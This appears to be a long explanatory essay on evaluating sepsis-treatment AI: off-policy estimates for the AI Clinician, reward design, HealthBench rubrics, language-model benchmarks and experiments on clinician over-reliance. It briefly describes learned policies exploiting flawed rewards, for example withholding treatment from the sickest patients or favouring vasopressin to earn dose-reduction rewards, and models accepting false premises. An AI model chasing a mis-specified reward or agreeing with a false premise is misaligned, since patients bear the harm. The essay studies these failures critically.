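Another method, doubly robust estimation, fills in some of the missing information with a model of how patients respond to treatment. This makes the estimates vary less, but errors in the model can make them wrong. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50. Their model gave the learned policy a score of about 70, which it could reach only by saving every patient and also shortening the average stay by more than half.

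The AI Clinician's developers "softened" the policy they were testing by assuming that it would take the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so that no record had a weight of exactly zero. The softened policy isn't quite the one a hospital would use. Over 18 steps, it would give about one patient in six at least one treatment that the system had not recommended. Records of treatment that differed from the advice also still count for very little. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single departure from the advice makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller.

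### Testing a reward against itself

Even a perfect estimate would be an estimate of R, the reward that somebody chose. The evaluation omits anything the reward omits, such as dialysis. The test can therefore show that a system meets its specification well without showing that the specification matches what people want.

One partial remedy is to evaluate a policy with rewards other than the one used to train it. Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues did this for ventilator settings in COVID-19 patients in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024). Their rewards combined measures of oxygen and carbon dioxide exchange with survival. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good at first, but 44% of those were suboptimal when the team changed the weight of each part of the reward. This method is useful for rejecting fragile policies, but it won't reveal a harm that all the rewards leave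 out.

An evaluation can be even more circular when it relies on the system's own estimates. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, Wanjari (2026) compared two policies partly by "Q-improvement", the system's estimate of how much more valuable the policy's action was than the doctor's. The new method scored 0.014 and the older one −0.017. Wanjari also counted the new policy's higher agreement with doctors in the last steps of a stay as a success (86% against 75%), although its overall agreement was lower (64% against 69%). Disagreement with doctors is therefore sometimes treated as an improvement and agreement sometimes as the goal, and neither measure uses evidence about how the new treatments would affect patients.

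### The 2018 evaluation of the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling on the 79,073 test stays to estimate a median value of 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's.

That result is hard to believe if taken literally. Without discounting, 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, but 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The discount makes the result even less plausible, because a survivor with a full 18-step record scores only about 84, so an average of 84.5 would require almost no deaths among such patients. The developers noted that attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed for 10 to 15 years. It seems more likely that the estimate relied heavily on patients who would have survived anyway.

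The comparison also depended on how the team estimated the doctors' behaviour. When they kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, the AI's lower confidence limit was above the doctors' upper limit only 66.4% of the time.

The developers' second argument was that patients died least often when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The vasopressor dose was close in 58% of cases. But doctors gave no vasopressor in 83% of cases and the system recommended none in 70%, so both doses must have been zero in at least 53% of cases. These made up nearly all the close matches, and patients who don't need a vasopressor are usually less ill.

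Gottesman and colleagues show that this kind of comparison can mislead. They plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy and found the same pattern, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They then made the same plot for a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anybody. Both produced similar curves, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable. Three of the AI Clinician's five developers, including Komorowski, co-wrote this warning, which appeared a few months before the AI Clinician paper.

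Jeter and colleagues argued that importance sampling leaves the hardest cases out of a policy's evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the system and the doctor choose differently, "little inference can be drawn", whichever of them was right. They meant this as a defence against the charge of bias, but it is also a serious limitation, because a hospital would buy the system for the cases where it disagrees with doctors. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* reports no off-policy estimate for its own sepsis policy, on the grounds that such methods may fail to tell obviously good policies from obviously bad ones.

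### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with noradrenaline first and may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, if the blood pressure stays low. The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025), used reinforcement learning only to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. A yes-or-no decision is easier to evaluate than a choice among 25 treatments, because the doctors' actions match the learned policy more often.

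The team trained the system on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the US. In those outside hospitals, the learned rule differed clearly from what doctors did:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
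| Median noradrenaline dose at that point (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule earned an estimated 31 more points of reward than the doctors when evaluated by importance sampling (margin of error 15 to 52). There was no clear difference among the 628 California patients alone (margin of error −48 to 129). In a separate analysis of the outside hospitals, patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, margin of error 0.73 to 0.91), after adjustment for how ill they were.

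The reward combined death in hospital with blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and noradrenaline dose. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide that uses this study as its example, reports a penalty of 20 points for a death and a reward of 1 point for lowering the noradrenaline dose. It warns that small rewards can add up over a stay and outweigh the penalty. Twenty reductions would cancel out a death, and the records run for up to 120 hours. Vasopressin reduces the need for noradrenaline, so this reward favours starting vasopressin whether or not the patient ultimately benefits.

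Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how much their result depended on such choices. When they gave every part of the reward equal weight, or used two-hour steps, the link with fewer deaths was no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues object that equal weighting makes death count even less, and would prefer a test in which the small rewards could never exceed the penalty for dying.

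Testing the rule in 227 other hospitals gave good evidence that the association isn't peculiar to California. It can't show that following the rule caused the lower death rate, because the same hidden factor could be at work in every hospital. For example, an attentive team might start both vasopressin and the right antibiotics early, and the data did not include antibiotic timing or the source of the infection. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an "E-value" of 1.46, meaning that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to matching the rule and to survival by a ratio of about that size each. That isn't a very strong link for something like prompt treatment of the infection.

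The team also tested whether matching the rule was associated with a death falling in an odd or even hour, which it shouldn't be, and found no association. This makes some methodological errors less likely, but the check would give the same result if the clinical team's attentiveness explained the main finding.

Randomised trials also give reason for caution. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that vasopressin and similar drugs multiply the risk of death by 0.95, with an uncertainty range of 0.87 to 1.04. The trials did not test this rule, and better timing might produce a larger benefit, but *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review from May 2026, still describes the best timing as uncertain. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced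 in-hospital mortality*, says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

### Asking experts

Since the statistics are unreliable, Gottesman and colleagues recommend that clinicians review the system at every stage, from the choice of states and reward to the final advice. This can catch gross errors. One of their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Such patients had often died despite aggressive treatment, and almost none had gone untreated, so the data gave no evidence that doing nothing was worse. Another system, which could decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, ventilated them noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned which patients needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when the team added fluids and vasopressors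 to its options.

Expert reviewers judge a system by their own idea of good treatment. That is enough to reject a policy that abandons the sickest patients, but it helps less when specialists disagree, and it could lead reviewers to mark down a system that had found something better. Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues interviewed nine intensive care staff in London for *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* and found that clinicians preferred suggestions that matched their own views.

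Approval of one version may also be weak evidence about the next. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy several times on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting point for grouping patients into states. The new policies matched the original on 26% of treatment choices.

### Running the system silently

A developer can also connect the system to live patient data without showing its advice to the staff on duty. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan for such a study at two NHS trusts. According to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registry entry for the follow-up study, investigators presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors.

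Silent running can reveal practical problems that tests on old records can miss. For example, the 2018 data listed laboratory results under the time when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician sometimes had results that the doctors were still waiting for. On a live ward, it would not have those results until the laboratory reported them.

In silent running, the standard of correctness comes from the doctors treating the patient, whose decisions are compared with the system's advice, and from the doctors who later judge the disagreements. The patient still receives the usual treatment, so nobody learns what would have happened if the system's advice had been followed. Silent running is a good way to find clearly unsafe advice before it reaches a patient, but it can't show whether unusual advice is better.

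### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can settle whether a treatment policy helps patients without anyone having to specify the right dose at each moment. It compares what happens to patients, so it relies on the investigators' choice of outcome. If they choose survival at 90 days, the trial can show that a policy that scored well on old records doesn't save lives, but it will miss any harm they didn't decide to measure.

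There is very little evidence of this kind for learned treatment policies in intensive care. A systematic review, *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2024), found no study showing that these policies improved patients' outcomes. Every study it covered used off-policy evaluation to report that the learned policy beat the clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues' study, published a year later, also used only old records. In March 2026, Murray and colleagues noted that the study shared this limitation with most AI tools in critical care.

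Imperial College London plans a prospective follow-up study that would run the AI Clinician at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. The registry entry lists the study as not yet enrolling. The study excludes patients who are not receiving full active treatment, which avoids applying a survival reward to people who have chosen comfort care. The vasopressin team also intends to try its model in hospitals, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

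Two randomised trials are relevant to this question, although neither tested a learned policy. In one, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, physicians treating 301 patients either received feedback from a language model on their sepsis care or received none. Compliance with SEP-1, the US sepsis measure, was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. Measuring compliance alone would have made the tool look like a clear success.

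The other trial, VASSPR, compares two simple rules for starting vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between a low threshold and a high one, set at noradrenaline doses of 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a main completion date of July 2026. A better result with the low threshold would support the learned rule's general preference for starting early, but not its hour-by-hour advice.

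Researchers have tested reinforcement learning on people outside intensive care. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite REINFORCE, a trial that used it to personalise messages encouraging patients to take their medication. An unhelpful message does little harm, so a system can learn from its mistakes, which would be unacceptable with vasopressors.

### Advice that doctors won't follow

A randomised trial also needs equipoise, meaning that doctors are unsure which treatment is better. Burton and colleagues warn that doctors and nurses may lose equipoise when the system recommends something they consider unwise. Doctors in VASSPR can check in advance whether they could accept either threshold. With a learned policy, they can't tell what they would have to accept until the system makes a recommendation.

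If doctors refuse some of the advice, the trial becomes much less informative. Suppose the policy would cut deaths from 40% to 36% if doctors always followed it. If they follow it for a random half of patients, deaths fall only to 38%, and the trial needs about four times as many patients to detect the difference. In practice, doctors would accept advice that resembled their own plans and reject the rest, so patients in both arms of the trial would mostly receive usual care.

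Gottesman and colleagues suggest limiting policies to treatments that doctors already use fairly often in similar patients. This makes the estimates from old records more reliable, and doctors would probably be more willing to follow the advice in a trial. They also suggest offering several options with a level of confidence for each, which leaves the choice to the clinician. Under the limit on treatments, the system can only help doctors choose among existing ones, although old records could not have shown whether a new treatment was safe.

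## Do language models narrow the gap?

For each system described so far, someone had to define good treatment through a reward, a set of labels or a list of rules. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, seems to need much less. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, including medical textbooks, guidelines and case reports, and a hospital can then instruct it in ordinary words.

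Many people already use language models for medical questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites figures from early 2026 of more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health. In a survey of over 1,000 physicians, 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for looking up medical evidence.

### What developers no longer have to write down

The fluid device described at the beginning let a patient's lungs fill up because nobody had written that risk into its requirements. A current language model, asked how to treat the same patient, will almost certainly mention the lungs, because so many of the texts it learned from mention them. The team that built the opioid system had to ask pain specialists which drugs count as long-acting, and a language model could have drafted that list in seconds. In Jackson's terms, the model already has much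 of the domain knowledge (E) and many of the requirements (R) that clinicians take for granted.

Instructions in ordinary words can also include phrases that formulas can't, such as the sepsis panel's "on a case-by-case basis".

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a good example of how plain instructions can change a language model's behaviour. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes how one model plays five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests that would add little, and one checks the work. The team first gave o3, then a leading OpenAI model, only a short instruction to ask questions, order tests and reach a diagnosis, and the average cost was $7,850 per case. With the five roles, the same model was about as accurate and the average cost was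 $2,397. Physicians working on the same cases spent an average of $2,963.

This result supports both the hopeful view and the sceptical one. A few paragraphs of instructions in English removed most of the wasteful testing. But o3 had presumably been trained on a lot of text about unnecessary tests, and it still ordered them until someone told it to limit testing.

### Where the specification went

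The sceptical view is that people still specify what a good answer is, but in other places, such as preference training. After initial training on text, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model to give the preferred answers higher scores. The usual formula is the one Tan and colleagues used to learn a reward from discharge summaries.

Suppose 100 doctors compare two answers about a patient in septic shock, and 60 prefer the one that recommends more fluid while 40 prefer the one that recommends an early vasopressor. If r is an answer's score, the formula requires:

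exp r(fluid) / (exp r(fluid) + exp r(vasopressor)) = 0.6

This gives r(fluid) − r(vasopressor) = ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Fluid has the higher score, so training that maximises the score pushes the model towards recommending fluid to everyone who asks. A split of 51 to 49 would push it in the same direction. The minority's view affects only the size of the difference, which a user can't see from the model's confident answer.

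A hospital can override this preference by instructing the model to follow the European guideline or to present both options. The hospital then makes the same choice that the developer of a rule-based program has to make. If it gives no instruction, the majority of raters have in effect made that choice for it.

### How a rubric works

Developers also need a way to mark answers, both to test a model and to provide a reward for training it. For open-ended medical questions they often use a rubric, a marking scheme that lists things a good or bad answer might contain. Each criterion carries points, from −10 to +10 in the best-known medical example. *TheraAgent* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

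score = points earned / maximum possible points

Suppose a doctor asks what to do next for the 70-kilogram patient with septic shock whose blood pressure is still low after 1.5 litres of fluid. Answer A recommends giving another 600 ml within the hour and then rechecking the pressure. Answer B recommends listening to the lungs and asking about heart failure, calls both more fluid and an early vasopressor reasonable, and also recommends rechecking within the hour.

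Two doctors set the points. One works in an emergency department and worries about delay, while the other works in intensive care and often sees patients who have had too much fluid.

| Criterion | Met by | Emergency doctor's points | Intensive care doctor's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a specific dose and time | A | +10 | +5 |
| Says to check the heart and lungs first | B | +3 | +7 |
| Mentions an early vasopressor as an option | B | +2 | +4 |
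| Says when to check the patient again | A and B | +5 | +4 |
| Presents more fluid as the only option | A | −2 | −4 |

The maximum is 20 points in both cases. With the emergency doctor's points, A earns 10 + 5 − 2 = 13, or 65%, and B earns 10, or 50%. With the intensive care doctor's points, A earns 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, or 25%, and B earns 15, or 75%.

The doctors agree on every criterion and on which answers meet it. They differ only over how much a specific dose is worth compared with caution, but that difference reverses the ranking. A model trained on the first set of points would learn to give orders promptly, and one trained on the second would learn to check first and offer alternatives.

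The rule for adding up the points also affects the score. HealthBench, which uses the scoring rule above, deducts points for a dangerous statement, but good statements elsewhere in the answer can offset the deduction. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead fails any answer that contains a potentially catastrophic error. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit unless an answer meets at least ten of them. If all 30 criteria had equal weight, an answer that met nine would score 30% under HealthBench's rule and zero under *ClinConsensus*'s.

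### HealthBench and the physicians behind it

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark for comparing models on 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of the conversations from types of situation that physicians had listed. Then 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote criteria for grading answers in each conversation. They wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model determines which criteria an answer meets.

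OpenAI also wrote 34 shared criteria for especially important behaviour, such as sending a patient to emergency care, and several physicians validated them. To check the automated grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI asked physicians whether answers met these criteria. Agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and agreement between GPT-4.1 and the physicians fell in the same range.

Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case was one answer paired with one criterion, and nearly all had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians giving verdicts at random at that rate would still agree about 65% of the time. Putting these figures into the kappa formula from the sepsis survey gives a little under 0.4, which is poor by that survey's standard.

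The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so developers would remove little of it by correcting for some physicians being stricter than others. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so it isn't clear how much of this remainder was inconsistency in individual physicians.

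One finding is surprising. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations according to whether they involved uncertainty:

| Type of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more about answers to medically uncertain questions than about answers to clear ones, but they disagreed about twice as often when the question left out relevant information. For example, whether "give more fluid" is good advice depends on the patient's heart, and if the question doesn't mention the heart, each physician has to assume how healthy it is. Labels for uncertainty and missing information explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions would help but wouldn't remove most of it.

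These figures probably understate how much physicians differ about what makes a good answer. The graders judged only whether an answer met criteria that other physicians had already validated. Nobody asked them whether a criterion belonged in the rubric or how many points it deserved, which was the only thing the emergency and intensive care doctors disagreed about.

### When the answer is known

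Some medical questions have an answer that later evidence confirms, such as a biopsy result. Language models now do very well on these. Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science* in October 2026, using 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
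|---|---|---|
| Very difficult cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The test is more realistic than an exam question. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues explain, each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system has to ask questions and order tests, and a second language model provides each finding only on request. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the second model generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

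The comparison was with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams that often handle such cases. It also covered only diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether patients would have received better treatment. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

Even when the correct diagnosis is known, scoring an answer takes a rubric, since "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*" can describe the same patient. In the 2025 version, a language model scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 using definitions written by physicians. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. When physicians checked the scoring, agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for other physicians' diagnoses. Agreement was much better than in HealthBench, although each figure comes from only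 56 diagnoses. The rubric works well because its authors had to decide only how close an answer had to be to the known diagnosis.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) criticises researchers for choosing benchmark tasks mainly because the data are available and the results are easy to evaluate. Tasks with a confirmed answer meet both conditions, but the semantic gap in them was already small. For many sepsis patients, no later test settles whether they had an infection, let alone how much fluid they should have received.

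### When experts differ

The GAPS benchmark was designed to measure how language models perform as clinical evidence becomes scarcer. Chen and colleagues used software to generate 92 questions about lung cancer from a US guideline, along with 1,691 rubric items for scoring the answers. The easiest questions ask for facts, such as how soon to rescan a small nodule. The next level asks for explanations, and the third asks for a decision that the guideline covers. The hardest questions describe patients for whom the evidence is sparse or conflicting.

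GPT-5 scored 0.72 out of 1 on factual questions and 0.68 on decisions the guideline covers, but only 0.45 on the hardest questions. The other four models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 0.35 on the hardest questions. Some models also made potentially catastrophic errors more often as the questions got harder. Claude Opus 4's rate of these errors rose from 3.3% on factual questions to 25% on the hardest, while GPT-5's stayed close to zero.

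The hardest level has only seven questions, and newer models have replaced all five that were tested. It's also unclear what a low score at that level means, because an AI system wrote the rubrics by searching the evidence and composing its own answer. Where the guideline doesn't settle the matter, the benchmark is therefore comparing one AI's judgement with another's.

In a further test, the team put a false statement into questions about decisions that the guideline covers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.62 to 0.33. A doctor who begins a question with "since every septic patient needs 30 ml/kg" may get an answer that accepts the premise.

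For current models, the best evidence comes from *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models by an international collaboration. It left out the original HealthBench because the scores of the eight models it tried were too close together to rank them usefully. It used a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 questions from clinicians and adjusts scores for the length of the answer. These are the scores out of 100 for six of the ten models that did best overall:

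| Model | Medical understanding | Diagnosis | Treatment | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 67.7 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 55.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.4 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 63.5 | 58.7 | 51.5 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5 | 56.8 | 39.1 | 21.0 |

The top ten models all scored lower on treatment than on diagnosis. The scores alone don't show whether the models are worse at treatment or the treatment rubrics contain more of their writers' personal preferences.

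The spread between models is more informative. The six models score within about four points of one another on medical understanding, but their scores on safety and ethics span more than 40 points. They seem to have learned much the same medicine but very different standards for a responsible answer, or at least standards that match this rubric to very different degrees. Training on more medical text probably wouldn't remove that difference, because it depends on what developers rewarded later in training.

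Changing the test can also reverse the ranking, as in the worked example. On HealthBench Professional's treatment questions, GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 63.3 to 55.5. On the treatment cases in PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also used, Claude Fable 5.1 wins by 60.9 to 44.6. PhysicianBench has models do clinical work in a simulated record system, and a model passes a case only if it gets every step right. The two benchmarks test somewhat different skills, so a hospital looking for the model that is "better at treatment" has to decide which skills it means.

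The HealthBench verdicts on hedging are more encouraging. This group of shared criteria covers whether an answer expresses a suitable amount of doubt, and physicians split on 19.2% of cases, less than for any other group. Their rate of disagreement on medically uncertain questions was unremarkable. Together, these results suggest that doctors who would treat a patient differently can often still agree on how a model should describe the choice. For the septic patient, that would favour instructing the model to explain both options rather than pick one.

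### What happened in clinics

Test scores don't show whether a model helps patients. In the randomised trial of sepsis feedback described earlier, a language model raised doctors' compliance with SEP-1 but did not clearly reduce deaths.

In a much larger deployment, Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model to check clinicians' decisions during patient visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the groups. OpenAI was a partner in the study, and the model is now old.

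The model already knew a great deal of medicine, but Penda still had to specify when it should interrupt clinicians. An earlier version of the tool waited for them to ask for advice. The version that Korom and colleagues studied runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians may ignore a yellow signal but must read a red one before they continue. Someone had to decide which concerns were serious enough to be red, and a clinic with more experienced staff might reasonably choose differently. Instructing the model could not get clinicians to act on its advice, so Penda also had to coach and encourage them.

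The main result also depends on a human standard, because the reviewing physicians decided what counted as an error. Their judgment is a reasonable standard for missed diagnoses and plainly wrong drugs, but it would be much less reliable for choices such as whether to give fluid or an early vasopressor.

### Which parts of the gap shrink?

Language models help with the part of the gap that consists of common knowledge. Developers no longer have to list every drug in a class or every routine exception to a rule, and they can state a goal in the words clinicians use.

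Facts missing from the record are a harder case. If two patients have the same record, a language model can't tell them apart any better than the AI Clinician could. But it can ask whether the patient's legs are swollen, even if the developer never thought of that question. Current models don't reliably ask for missing information. *InclusionMed* sorted the HealthBench Professional criteria into eight types, and gathering information was the weakest type for seven of the top ten models, with a median pass rate of 66%. Training could probably improve this, but developers would need to know how much a model should ask. A doctor treating a patient in shock, for example, may not want to answer five questions before getting a recommendation. Physicians disagreed about the criteria on seeking context in 30% of cases, more than for any other shared HealthBench criteria.

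Language models don't remove disagreement among experts, and they make it harder to find. In a rule-based program, the developer's choice appears as a number, such as 30 ml/kg, which a hospital can read, dispute and change. In a language model, the same choice may depend on thousands of raters' preferences and on the points in a rubric that the hospital has never seen. The hospital can write an instruction to override that choice, which is much easier than rewriting software. But it would then have to write its own rubric to check that the model follows the instruction for every kind of patient.

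## Does leaving the final decision to a clinician close the gap?

A hospital can require a clinician to approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it, even if nobody can write down everything the system should do. The developer then doesn't have to specify that a patient overloaded with fluid should get no more, because the doctor will see the swollen legs and reject the recommendation. Many clinical AI systems, including the AI Clinician, are advisory in this sense.

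Habli and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to a clinician creates a dilemma. If clinicians work out the right treatment for themselves before looking at the advice, the system adds little. If they don't, they have no basis for refusing and will accept bad advice along with good. Engineers also can't show that the system is safe by testing only the software, because safety depends on the software and the clinician together.

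How serious the dilemma is depends on what clinicians actually do with advice, and researchers have tested this in several experiments.

### How often do doctors stop unsafe advice?

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians on a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

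Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract gives 92%, but that figure also counts cases where physicians only asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to a refusal. The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If a real system made 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 were unsafe, physicians would stop 83 of the unsafe ones at these rates and let 17 through. They would also stop 261 safe ones, so about three quarters of the recommendations they stopped would be safe.

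The rates in a real hospital could well be worse. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, and they acknowledge that making the unsafe ones extreme may have made those easier to catch. The physicians were under no time pressure and had committed to a dose before they saw the advice. Eye tracking of 19 of them showed that they looked more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but no more at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised a strange dose without investigating the reason for it.

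Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the "nurse" then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had intended to stop the unsafe advice agreed to let it through.

Festor and colleagues concede that sepsis treatment has no agreed ground truth. They designed the unsafe recommendations to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and an independent panel of intensive care doctors checked them. The experiment therefore measured how often physicians reject advice that their colleagues would also reject. Like expert review during testing, leaving the final decision to a clinician catches gross errors but could block a better treatment. It may also miss a dose that looks ordinary but is wrong for a particular patient. The range of ordinary-looking doses is wide, since the physicians' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

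### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Doctors can do more with advice than accept or reject it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive care clinicians, who thought aloud as they treated four patients. The researchers chose cases in which the system's recommendations differed from what most doctors had done.

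Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Two always accepted at least part of it, and three either accepted it completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they were. The other 12 "negotiated", for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or giving the fluid first and waiting to see whether the vasopressor was necessary. The clinicians' choices matched the system's 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't.

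The clinicians often disagreed with the system because of things missing from its specification. Eleven wanted to examine the patient further, for example by using ultrasound or by raising the legs to see whether extra blood returning to the heart would help. The system had no access to such findings. One clinician compared its recommendation of 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eight expected the system to follow the guidelines, and some lost confidence when it recommended a vasopressor before fluid.

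The 2023 study couldn't show whether negotiated decisions were better, although negotiation seems to offer a way out of the dilemma because the clinician uses the advice without accepting it blindly or starting from scratch. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such decisions were better, using a different AI system and 228 US critical care physicians.

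The researchers first evaluated the system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its advice scored better than the doctors' actual treatment overall, but not in some kinds of complex case. Clinicians most want help with complex cases, so the researchers built the experiment around six such patients. Five sepsis experts rated every available treatment for each patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), and the researchers counted the top-rated treatments, between one and four per patient, as optimal.

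| What the physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have if they had simply followed it. They often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor instead of none. When the advice was poor, these nearby treatments were much more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me".

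The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the advice helped. Physicians also showed signs of over-reliance. They chose the exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time with advice, compared with 8.0% without it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. The two less prescriptive formats, which the researchers had hoped would encourage independent thinking, did no better than no advice. When the system wrongly warned against a good treatment, physicians mostly avoided that treatment.

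So the dilemma is too strict, because advice can be useful to a doctor who doesn't follow it, at least as judged by the five experts.

### Over-reliance

In other medical tasks, there is often a known answer, which makes over-reliance easier to measure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

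| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers supplied these suggestions themselves instead of using a real product, so the figures reflect how people respond to apparent AI advice more than how a working product would perform.

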